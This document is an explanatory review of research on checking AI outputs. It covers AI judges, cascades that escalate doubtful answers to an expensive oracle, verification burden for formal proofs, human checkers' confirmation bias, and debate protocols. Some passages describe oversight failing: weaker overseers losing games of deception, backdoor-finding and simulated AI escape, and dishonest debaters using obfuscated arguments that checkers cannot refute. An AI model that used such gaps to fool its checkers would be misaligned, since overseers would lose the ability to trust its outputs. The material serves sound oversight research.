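AI judges can also be reliable enough to rank models but not to check individual answers. On web design tasks, they ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human annotators did, but agreed with the humans on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Their errors average out over hundreds of tasks, but that doesn't help a user who needs to know whether one web page works.

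The largest tasks were to build a complete software project from a written description. Checking such a project properly can take hundreds of tests, so the team had an AI agent evaluate it instead. The agent chose among up to four versions of a project, and 57.9% of the time it picked the one that did best on the real tests. Better instructions, such as telling the agent not to repair the code before grading it, raised this to 67.4%. Even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%.

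*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, likewise finds that checking is often the bottleneck in training them. But neither work measures how much effort a good check takes compared with the task itself. The Qwen team's experiments show that low-effort checks fail in many ways, but they don't show that checking now takes more effort than generating.

### The price of proving a program correct

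For software, we can at least measure the effort of checking. A programmer can write a formal specification of what a program should do and then prove that the program meets it. One proposal asks anyone who publishes AI-written proofs of this kind to report the *verification burden*, which is the effort spent on the proof divided by the effort of writing the program with ordinary testing. If a model uses 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. For seL4, an operating-system kernel that humans proved correct, the program took about 4 person-years and the proof about 20, so the burden was about 5.

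A proof takes little effort to check because someone has already done the harder job of finding it. If the overseers have to find the proof, a burden of 5 means that checking takes five times as much effort as the work being checked. If the generator's developer finds it, the overseers need only run the proof checker and read the specification. The specification still takes time to prepare. For CLEVER, a benchmark of programs with Lean proofs, people spent an average of about 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it.

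The ratio would also show whether proofs take disproportionately more effort as programs get harder. Little data exists for AI agents, because benchmarks rarely report separately the tokens spent on programs and on proofs. The proposal's author expects the burden to vary by a factor of 3 to 10 within one kind of software and 10 to 100 between kinds, but bases this on toy problems and intuition. A single figure can also leave out later work, since a proof may need repairs whenever the program changes.

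### People who look things up

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that doing research doesn't necessarily help human checkers. Their main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

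GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with the suggestions answered 73% correctly, and those without them answered 74% correctly. Each participant did up to 16 hours of research, at $17.50 per question, but on average did no better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it.

The research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the research was of some use. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second round of the experiment didn't prevent the rise in confidence for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants found support for some claim in the answer and took it as support for the conclusion. The budget rule assumes that each further minute of checking catches more errors, but further minutes often made these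 participants more confident in a wrong answer.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, but two others did little better than guessing. Ten people are too few to draw conclusions from, but it would be cheap to test whether checkers do better if they form their own view first.

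In a smaller task, 192 people questioned a chatbot for about seven minutes per question. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who had first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and think participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues add that their own null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly." Most of their participants were not experts, the model they used dates from 2023, and their study didn't compare easier questions with harder ones.

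### Difficulty and the ability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. They had models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat the other, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if trusted models vetted stronger ones, in one or more steps. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about hidden identities), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape.

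A wider gap between generator and checker is a different problem from a harder question. If a team replaces its generator with a stronger one and keeps the same checker, the gap grows even if users ask the same questions. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions were equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may have done better because they knew more of the answers. The experiment therefore can't show how debate would perform on questions that no judge could answer alone.

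## Sending each answer to a cheap or an expensive check

Cheap checks are more reliable on some answers than on others, so a team can run one on every answer and pass only the doubtful answers to the oracle, which is called *escalation*. A *cascade* is a fixed series of checks, run from cheapest to most expensive. AI companies also use cascades to screen live conversations for misuse. Whether escalation works on hard questions depends mostly on how the cheap check scores them.

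### Accept, reject or call the oracle

Suppose a cheap check estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and its estimates are accurate, so 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. An expert can settle whether an answer is correct in 10 minutes. Accepting a wrong answer loses 100 minutes, and rejecting a correct one loses 50 because good work is thrown away. At a score of 0.95, accepting the answer loses 5 minutes on average, which is less than the expert would take. At 0.5, accepting loses 50 minutes on average and rejecting loses 25, so calling the expert is better. Overall, the team loses the least time by accepting answers scored above 0.9, rejecting those below 0.2 and sending the rest to the expert.

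Kiyani and colleagues proved that when scores match the true odds, no rule based on the score beats the best pair of thresholds. Those thresholds depend on how many minutes each kind of error loses and how long the expert takes. If a false accept loses 1,000 minutes, the upper threshold rises to 0.99. If instead the expert needs 40 minutes, the middle band disappears, because at every score either accepting or rejecting loses less than 40 minutes on average. The team should then accept answers scoring above two-thirds and reject the rest. As with the equal-marginal-benefit rule, a hard question may not be worth an oracle call if the call itself takes much longer.

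If 70% of answers are correct, a check that gives every answer a score of 0.7 matches the true odds on average, but its scores are useless for separating correct answers from wrong ones. A useful check also needs scores that are often close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. They had GPT-4o-mini solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, and used another model, DeepSeek-Chat, as the cheap check. The scores were an average of 0.467 away from 0.5 on level 2, out of a possible 0.5, but only 0.358 away on level 5. The gap between the average scores of correct and wrong solutions was 0.57 on level 2 and 0.37 on level 5.

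Their algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, therefore avoided a smaller share of oracle calls on hard problems. On level 5 mathematics problems, it solved 60% with 2 calls per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 calls when the oracle checked every attempt. That is 29% fewer calls for a loss of 3.5 percentage points. The algorithm did better on small Sudoku puzzles, where the oracle judged one digit at a time and the scores were sharper. It solved 43.1% with 2.87 calls per puzzle, compared with 44.2% and 5.32 calls when the oracle checked every digit, and 33.6% when the oracle was never called. That is 46% fewer calls than checking every digit, for a loss of about one percentage point.

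The algorithm does not measure difficulty separately. It makes more oracle calls on hard problems only because the cheap check's scores are less decisive there. If those scores stay decisive on hard questions, the number of calls stays low and errors rise instead. Checking costs that stay flat as questions get harder can therefore be a sign of more errors.

### Why the oracle is needed even when the check is confident

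Nobody knows the right thresholds in advance, so Selective Strong Verification adjusts them as answers arrive. Whenever the oracle marks an answer wrong, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers it if the answer scored below. For a target false-accept rate of 20%, each rise is four times as large as each fall, so the threshold settles where one wrong answer in five scores above it. The algorithm adjusts the lower threshold in the same way, using correct answers and the target for false rejects.

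This works only for answers that reach the oracle. If the upper threshold falls too low, wrong answers go straight to users with no verdict to reveal them, and the system could end up accepting almost everything. To catch this, the algorithm also calls the oracle on a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject by itself. If that share is 10%, each verdict from a random call counts ten times in the adjustment, to make up for the nine similar answers the oracle didn't check.

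These random calls let Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates end up near their targets, whatever questions arrive and however poor the cheap check is. A poor check leads to more oracle calls. But the guarantee is loose for short runs. With a 20% target, random calls on 10% of answers, and one of the step sizes they used, their formula gives 95% confidence that the false-accept rate is below about 55% after 1,000 wrong answers and below about 23% after 100,000.

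The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. If easy and hard questions produce equally many wrong answers, a system that accepts 5% of the wrong easy answers and 35% of the wrong hard ones meets a 20% target exactly. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this and leave question-dependent thresholds to future work.

### Choosing among several cheap checkers

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap checkers with different prices. Its algorithm, OMVV, keeps a weight for each checker and picks one at random for each answer, favoring those with higher weights. The chosen checker reads the question and the answer and gives a score. OMVV also measures agreement, which is the share of the generator's other answers to the same question that match this one. A logistic regression, fitted separately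 for each checker on past oracle verdicts, combines the score and the agreement into an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

OMVV compares this estimate with the checker's own pair of thresholds, since a score of 0.8 may mean different things from different models. It then accepts the answer, rejects it or calls the oracle, and it sometimes calls the oracle at random even when the estimate is decisive. OMVV uses these random calls only to adjust the system, so an accepted answer stays accepted even if the oracle finds it wrong. A team using the method would presumably want to withdraw such an answer.

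After each oracle verdict, OMVV adjusts the thresholds of the checker it used. It also updates the weights, which fall faster for checkers that are expensive or whose estimates are far from the oracle's verdicts. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, over a long run, OMVV's average loss per answer, which combines price and inaccuracy, approaches that of the best single checker in the pool. They also prove a guarantee on error rates like the earlier one. But the loss result compares OMVV with one checker used throughout, so it doesn't guarantee that OMVV will change checkers when the questions become harder.

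They tested it with two small checkers, which cost a tenth and a fifth as much as the oracle. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, working through alternating blocks of easy and hard questions. They used 400 problems from MATH, 200 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, 400 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 600 algebra problems from DeepMind Mathematics. For comparison, they ran Selective Strong Verification with each checker alone. The table gives the share of questions solved and the average checking cost per answer, where one oracle call costs 1.

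| Data set | Cheaper checker alone | Dearer checker alone | OMVV with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.8%, 0.37 | 69.8%, 0.34 | 73.3%, 0.31 |
| ZebraLogic | 75.0%, 0.37 | 72.5%, 0.40 | 85.5%, 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 80.3%, 0.29 | 80.5%, 0.34 | 83.3%, 0.28 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 92.7%, 0.27 | 93.8%, 0.37 | 96.7%, 0.26 |

OMVV also kept both error rates below the 20% target on all four data sets. The single checkers let through between 26% and 84% of wrong answers, which shows that the guarantee means little on streams this short. On MATH, the two checkers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. The cheaper checker let through 77% of the wrong answers and called the oracle on only 27% of all answers.

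OMVV chose the cheaper checker with a probability of 0.551 on easy MATH problems and 0.190 on hard ones. At the prices above, this raises the average price of a cheap check by about a quarter, from about 0.145 to 0.181 of the price of an oracle call. OMVV changed checkers because the oracle's verdicts showed the cheaper one doing worse, and nobody had to label the problems as easy or hard.

This shift probably explains only a small part of the gain in accuracy. OMVV chooses a checker based on past results, without using the question, so it can't match checkers to difficulty when easy and hard problems alternate one by one. Yet in a test on MATH with that ordering, it solved 72.5% of the problems, compared with 72.3% when they came in blocks of 100. The agreement signal may matter more, but the table doesn't separate its effect from that of having two checkers.

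The savings also depend on the oracle's price. On three of the four data sets, OMVV called the oracle more often than the more expensive checker did alone, but it cost less overall because its cheap checks cost less. If the oracle were a human expert, the price of cheap checks would hardly matter, and OMVV would cost more than that checker on those data sets, though it would still let through far fewer errors.

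### Four groups of answers

The methods above decide whether an answer needs the oracle. In BudgetVerify, Jenq and Shen instead choose how thoroughly one model should check its own answer to a question about a company's financial report. The light check assumes the answer is right and corrects only obvious slips, such as a figure copied from the wrong year. The heavy check first solves the question without seeing the answer, does the arithmetic with a calculator and searches the report for the figures it used. It then compares its result with the original answer. Hiding the answer should help avoid the problem that Recchia and colleagues found in people, who became more confident in wrong answers as they researched them.

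A small program called a router assigns each answer no check, the light check or the heavy check. It uses only information available before any check, including the length of the question, how many time periods the question mentions, whether it asks for a ratio or a percentage, and the size of the table. It also uses the generator's stated confidence, formula and sources. Some signals combine these two kinds of information, such as a percentage question answered in dollars, or a formula without any figures to put into it.

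To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three options on 6,251 questions and recorded which answers were correct and how many tokens each option used. They then labeled each question with the option that scored highest on correctness minus λ times token use. A larger λ puts more weight on saving tokens relative to accuracy. They trained a separate router for each of 26 values of λ and repeated this for six models, three from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family.

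On 1,147 test questions, routing gave a better trade-off between accuracy and tokens than treating every answer alike, for all six models. The first tokens used for checking brought the largest gains. With some models, routing matched or beat applying the heavy check to every answer, probably because a heavy check sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. These results slightly overstate routing's performance because the curves include only the routers that did best on the test questions, whereas a real team would have to choose one beforehand. The token counts also exclude running every option on the training questions.

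Jenq and Shen explain the pattern by sorting 1,500 training questions into four groups. In one group the generator's answer is already right. In the others it is wrong, and either the light check fixes it, only the heavy check fixes it, or neither does. A check could fix many of the weakest Qwen model's answers. Most of the strongest models' answers were already right, so the router mainly had to leave them alone.

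Suppose 1,000 answers fall into four groups: 700 are right, 120 are wrong but a light check can fix them, 80 are wrong and only a heavy check can fix them, and 100 are wrong and neither can fix them. A light check costs 1 unit, and a heavy one costs 4 and fixes everything a light one does. Giving every answer a heavy check would cost 4,000. A router that sent all the wrong answers, and only those, to the heavy check would spend 1,200, a third of it on answers that neither check can fix. A router that could identify each answer's group would make the same 200 corrections for 440. Even a perfect prediction of which answers are wrong is therefore a poor guide to spending, because it doesn't identify which check, if any, would fix them.

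The last group probably contains many of the hardest questions, but checking them can still be useful. BudgetVerify always returns an answer, so its scoring gives no credit for discovering that an answer is wrong without finding the right one. A team that can withhold an answer or ask an analyst would benefit from that discovery, so some of the 100 answers would be worth checking for that team.

### More answers or more checking

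A team can have the generator try again instead of checking an answer more thoroughly. The simplest way to use the extra attempts is a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer and needs no checker. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares voting with a checker that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The checker can assess each answer several times, and the system submits the answer with the best average score.

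When Singhi and colleagues counted all the computation, the checker needed 8 times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy on MATH, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. The pattern was the same for a larger model, a reasoning model and a set of science questions, though the multiples differed. Earlier comparisons had made the checker look efficient because they counted only the answers. With 32 checks per answer, it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many answers. But a check in this experiment could be twice as long as an answer, so one answer with 32 checks took as much computation as 65 unchecked answers.

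Checking helped most on hard problems. With a lot of computation, it raised the success rate on the hardest level of MATH by up to 30% relative to voting. On a more advanced competition, it nearly doubled the success rate but used 256 times the computation. When the correct answer is rare among the attempts, voting fails no matter how many attempts there are, but a good checker can still pick it out. For easy questions, a few more attempts and a vote are usually a better use of computation. Voting needs answers that can be compared directly, such as numbers, so it is harder to use for essays or large programs.

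Singhi and colleagues found that when a team uses a checker, the best number of answers grows with the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per answer grows with the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, a team should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many answers and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

Iyengar found that no such rule works everywhere. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a system that generates many answers and submits one of those the checker accepts, chosen at random. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, and the checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, then the chance of submitting a correct answer can never exceed

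tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator gets a question right 20% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy is 69%. If it gets the question right only 2% of the time, the ceiling is about 16%, and generating thousands more answers won't raise it. Cutting the share of wrong answers the checker accepts from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%. On hard questions, a better checker can therefore raise accuracy far more than extra answers can.

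Repeating the same kind of check may not produce a better one. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight AI judges to compare asking one judge with taking a majority of nine calls. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the extra calls made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra calls raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with 4 answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Making nine calls every time was never the best policy on either set.

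A checker can even lower the success rate when there is only one answer to check. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a coding agent's single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Requiring an AI checker's approval reduced that to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct attempts and there was nothing to replace them. A withheld answer counts as a failure here, so the checker could still be worthwhile if a bad code change does more damage than no change.

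Iyengar proposes running a pilot on questions with known answers to measure the generator and checker, then using the formula to choose the split. On new questions, the best version of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best split in every setting, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, adds an option that such comparisons often leave out, which is to have the checker answer the question itself. If choosing among a weaker model's answers gains nothing over this, the team should use the checker as the generator. That is more accurate and also cheaper, because the checker no longer has to read the other model's answers.

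*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies a system that may release an answer only after it passes an expensive check, called the oracle. A cheap score decides which answers go to the oracle. Suppose that generating and scoring an answer costs 1 and an oracle call costs 10. One answer in ten gets a high score, half of the high-scoring answers are correct, and all low-scoring answers are wrong. If only high-scoring answers go to the oracle, finding a correct one takes an average of 20 answers and 2 calls, at a cost of 40. Sending every answer would cost 220. The best rule is to call the oracle when the chance that an answer is correct exceeds the cost of the call divided by the expected cost of the whole search, here 10/40 or 25%. A successful call saves the cost of continuing, so when the search is expected to cost more, it is worth checking less promising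 answers.

Suppose a harder question has only one correct answer in 200 instead of one in 20. If the cheap score stays sharp, high scores become ten times rarer, but half of the high-scoring answers are still correct. The system then needs 200 answers but still only 2 oracle calls, at a cost of 220. If high scores are as common as before but only 5% of those answers are correct, it needs 200 answers and 20 oracle calls, ten times as many, at a cost of 400. Both questions are equally hard for the generator, so the difference in oracle calls comes entirely from the quality of the cheap score.

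A real system doesn't know these percentages. Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm, ADAP, that starts with a few answers and sends the highest-scoring ones to the oracle. If none passes, it roughly doubles its budget, generates more answers, ranks them together with the unchecked ones from earlier rounds and tries again. Its expected cost is at most 154 times the lowest possible, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. That multiple is too large to be useful in practice, but it doesn't grow with difficulty, so questions that are cheap to solve stay fairly cheap. They also prove that without some assumption like this about the scores, no method can guarantee a fixed multiple.

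In experiments, the cheapest fixed policy that solved every problem cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming problems. Fixed policies with the same average cost as ADAP succeeded in only 74% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials. These figures cover only problems that the generator solved at least once in 512 attempts, which excluded 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. ADAP would keep doubling its budget forever on a problem that the generator can't solve, so a team would need a rule for giving up. Most of the team's spending might go to problems it eventually abandons.

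### Estimating difficulty before checking

A system that sets a budget before checking needs to estimate difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows that difficulty can be estimated from the model's internal activity before it writes anything. Simple statistical probes of this activity predicted how hard people find a competition problem, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They were less accurate at predicting how often the model itself would succeed, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. How hard the model finds a problem is a better guide to where it will fail, so a probe trained on human ratings would more accurately predict the less useful quantity. The probes became less reliable when models reasoned for longer, as current models usually do.

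A trial run is another way to tell which questions are hard. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) gives every question a few attempts, drops the solved ones and spends the rest of the budget on the others. But it decides which questions are solved by using known correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. Iyengar tried a more realistic version on programming problems, counting a question as finished once an answer passed a few public tests. Moving the unspent budget to the other questions raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point, partly because no model ever solved most of those questions.

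Difficulty also varies within a question, so a single rating for the whole question can't show which steps need more checking. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026), a model proposes several next steps at each point in a solution. Simple rules discard malformed steps without calling the checker, and the number of remaining steps sent to the checker depends on how uncertain the choice looks. On MATH, this gave higher accuracy than methods such as majority voting and choosing among complete solutions, with 44% fewer calls to the checker.

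All of these estimates can fail on a hard question that looks easy. The generator may make the same mistake in every attempt, so that its answers agree, and the cheap checker may share the mistake. The wrong answer then scores above the upper threshold and reaches the oracle only by chance. Suppose 9,000 answers score above that threshold, including 100 on an unusual topic where half are wrong. Sending a random 2% of the 9,000 to the oracle will cover about two answers on that topic and find about one error. One error is enough to move the general threshold a little, but not to show that the topic is a problem.

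When the mix of questions changes, a router trained on old data may misroute answers without warning. Jenq and Shen tested their router on new reports, but these came from the same collection as the training questions. Dughmi and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to avoid predictors of difficulty, and their method, ADAP, uses only the scores and verdicts for the question at hand. They compared ADAP with a policy that sorted problems into classes by their true difficulty, which no real predictor would know, and gave each class its own budget. With three classes, that policy cost 1.2 times as much as ADAP on mathematics and 1.6 times as much on programming. It needed five classes to beat ADAP on mathematics and ten on programming.

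Adaptive thresholds can follow a change, but with a delay. If random checks cover 10% of accepted answers, about nine wrong answers get through for each one the checks find. Larger adjustments shorten the delay but make the thresholds fluctuate even when nothing has changed. The guaranteed error rate is also an average over the whole run, so a long easy period can hide a high error rate in a hard one.

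Replacing the generator also changes the mix of errors. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming tasks and found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. If the checker gives a score, resetting its threshold for the new generator can correct much of this. On mathematics problems, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller one. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did so. A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to reset, so a team that upgrades its generator may have to write new tests.

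## How few human judgments a debate needs

In the cascades above, the oracle judges a whole answer, so each call may take longer when the question is harder. Debate between two AI models is meant to avoid this, because the *judge*, a person or a weaker model, rules only on the small point where their argument ends. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and theorists have since proved bounds on how much judging it takes. In some of these results, the number of human judgments is fixed however long the argument is, while in others it multiplies with every level of the argument. The difference comes mostly from how much work the debaters do to find a mistake.

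*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One model writes a large code change and another reviews it for faults. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up a version number, which takes about a minute whether the change has fifty lines or five thousand.

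### Checking one step in a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the work of judging by the number of bits the judge has to read. It treats a yes-or-no question as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The last gate gives the answer.

One debater, Alice, claims the answer is no, and the other, Bob, claims it is yes. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate. This is a form of *cross-examination*. If every output follows from its gate's inputs, the final answer is right, so if Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate's output must be wrong. If Alice's list is correct, Bob has no error to point to.

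Bob needs log2(s) bits to single out one gate in a circuit of s gates. The judge reads those bits, the output Alice gave for that gate, and its two inputs, which makes

log2(s) + 3

bits in total. That is about 23 bits for a computation with a million gates and about 33 for one with a billion. A thousandfold increase in the computation adds only ten bits to the judge's reading.

This bound counts only what the judge reads. Alice has to write a million or a billion values, so the transcript is as long as the computation, and Bob has to search it for a mistake. The judge also needs to know the circuit's layout to tell what kind of gate Bob has pointed to.

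A second protocol has a much shorter transcript. The debaters start at the last gate and work back through the circuit, taking turns to point to the input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the original question that the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit per level plus that last bit. If a circuit has a million gates in 1,000 levels, the transcript shrinks from a million bits to 1,000, but the judge has to read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

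No protocol can work with many fewer than 23 bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach at most about 2^k places in the question and the transcript. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, k must be at least 20. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least 17 bits.

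The paper's main theorem covers a larger class of problems, called PSPACE/poly. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, though the time it needs may be astronomical. It may also use a helper text prepared for each input length. According to the theorem, these are exactly the problems that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's work. In an ordinary debate, the judge runs a computation on the transcript to decide who won. Here Alice writes out that computation, and Bob points to an error in it.

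The paper's conclusion that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, whatever the problem, leaves out the constant of proportionality. If the judge's original computation had n³ gates for an input of n bits, cross-examination would require reading about 63 bits for a million-bit input, which is still very little.

The debaters do far more work than the judge, and the theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power. For example, a computation of 2^100 steps is too long to write out, so Alice states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 100 rounds the judge has a single step to check. The transcript stays short, but to choose the right half, Bob must know what the memory should contain at the midpoint, which could take 2^99 steps to work out.

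### From bits to human judgments

Most arguments in ordinary language can't be reduced to logic gates, because somebody has to judge whether a clause is fair or a study is sound. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats such judgments as an oracle that anyone can query but nobody can inspect. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, so people need to answer only the judge's queries.

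The paper's example is a contract written by an AI model. Companies and governments have lost millions through misplaced commas, so every passage matters, but it would cost too much to have an expert read the whole contract each time the model needs feedback. In the debate, Alice writes out a full argument of T steps that the contract is sound, Bob points to a faulty step, and a human judges that step. The debaters' work grows roughly as T log T. The judge's computing time grows as log T multiplied by the length of a question to the human. The number of human judgments stays constant. If T rises from a million steps to a billion, the debaters' work rises about 1,500-fold and the judge's computing time rises by 50%.

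The honest debater can win with this amount of work even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This is a large improvement on the 2018 proposal, in which the honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. In exchange, Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge. For a code change, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

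People also disagree, and the same person may answer differently on different days. A second theorem therefore treats each human judgment as a probability. Suppose a researcher asks a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this estimate, the judge asks a number of raters whether they see a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three quarters.

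The number of human judgments now depends on how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in these probabilities. If a shift of one percentage point in each judgment can move the probability of the final result by at most K points, the number of judgments grows as K². The debaters' work grows as K² T log T, where T is the number of steps in the argument. Leaving constants aside, debate saves human effort only if K is below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for an argument of a million steps.

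The number of human judgments can be constant and still be large. With K equal to 1, the protocol as printed would need about 20 million judgments of the one disputed step, because it has to estimate very precisely what share of people agree. The authors also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants. A practical debate would have to accept much rougher estimates, which the theorem doesn't cover.

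### What the second debater adds

Cryptographers have long had ways to check a powerful computer's work without a second computer to argue against it. In the interactive proofs mentioned earlier, a weaker *verifier* questions a single *prover*. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, lists two requirements: an honest prover must have a high probability of convincing the verifier of a true statement, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

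One of Wang's examples concerns the remainders of square numbers. Squares divided by 7 leave only the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4, so 3 never occurs. With a divisor hundreds of digits long, nobody could list all the remainders, but a prover can still show that some number never occurs. The verifier secretly squares a random number, tosses a coin, and on tails also multiplies the square by the number in question, then sends the prover the remainder. If the claim is true, the remainder of the product can't be that of a square, so a powerful enough prover can tell how the coin fell. If the claim is false, both kinds of message look alike and the prover has to guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

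A theorem extends this to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof turns the computation into polynomials, for instance by replacing "A and B" with a × b. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from a million, a false polynomial will almost always give the wrong value. Another result lets a verifier check a suitably encoded proof by reading three bits chosen at random.

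Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that both theorems are false when the computation may consult a black box, such as a person. The verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at points that correspond to no real question. A person can judge clause 12 or 13 of a contract, but no known formula for that person's judgment gives a value at a point that corresponds to no clause.

Without the algebra, a lone prover can cheat easily. Suppose a contract is sound only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, and the prover lies about one. A verifier with no hint about which one would have to ask a human to judge nearly all of them. In a debate, the opponent points to the bad clause and the human judges only that one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work efficiently for every computation that relies on an oracle.

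Chen and colleagues would still like to do without the second debater, because debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They found two cases in which a single prover is enough. In one, the result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments is wrong. If that share is 5%, a prover has to lie about more than 5% of the judgments to change the result, and 60 random checks would catch such a prover about 95% of the time. The number of checks is the same whether the argument uses a thousand judgments or a million. The full protocol is more complicated, because the prover might also misstate which questions the argument involves. Its most efficient version needs a number of human judgments inversely proportional to the tolerated share of errors, but is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

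In the other case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and one query is enough. A database can be put into this form, but no one knows how to do the same for human judgment.

Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer could make many tasks tolerant of errors. That helps against honest mistakes, but it wouldn't protect the contract. If three people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, the prover can change the result by misreporting two of the 3,000 answers, a smaller share than one in 1,000.

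### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate needs only a fixed number of human judgments if Bob can find the faulty step. When Alice writes out every step, he can find it by checking them one by one. But the full argument for a hard question may be far too long to write out. In *recursive* debate, Alice gives only a few *sub-claims*, smaller statements that together support the answer. Bob picks one to dispute, Alice breaks it down further, and they repeat this until a human can judge what remains. If Bob doesn't know which sub-claim is false, he may dispute the wrong one.

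*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people who defended wrong answers in test debates could often use arguments whose flaws neither debater could locate. The paper calls these *obfuscated arguments*. Its simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none, by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims must be false, but neither can say which, because someone who could do so for every X would be able to find the factors.

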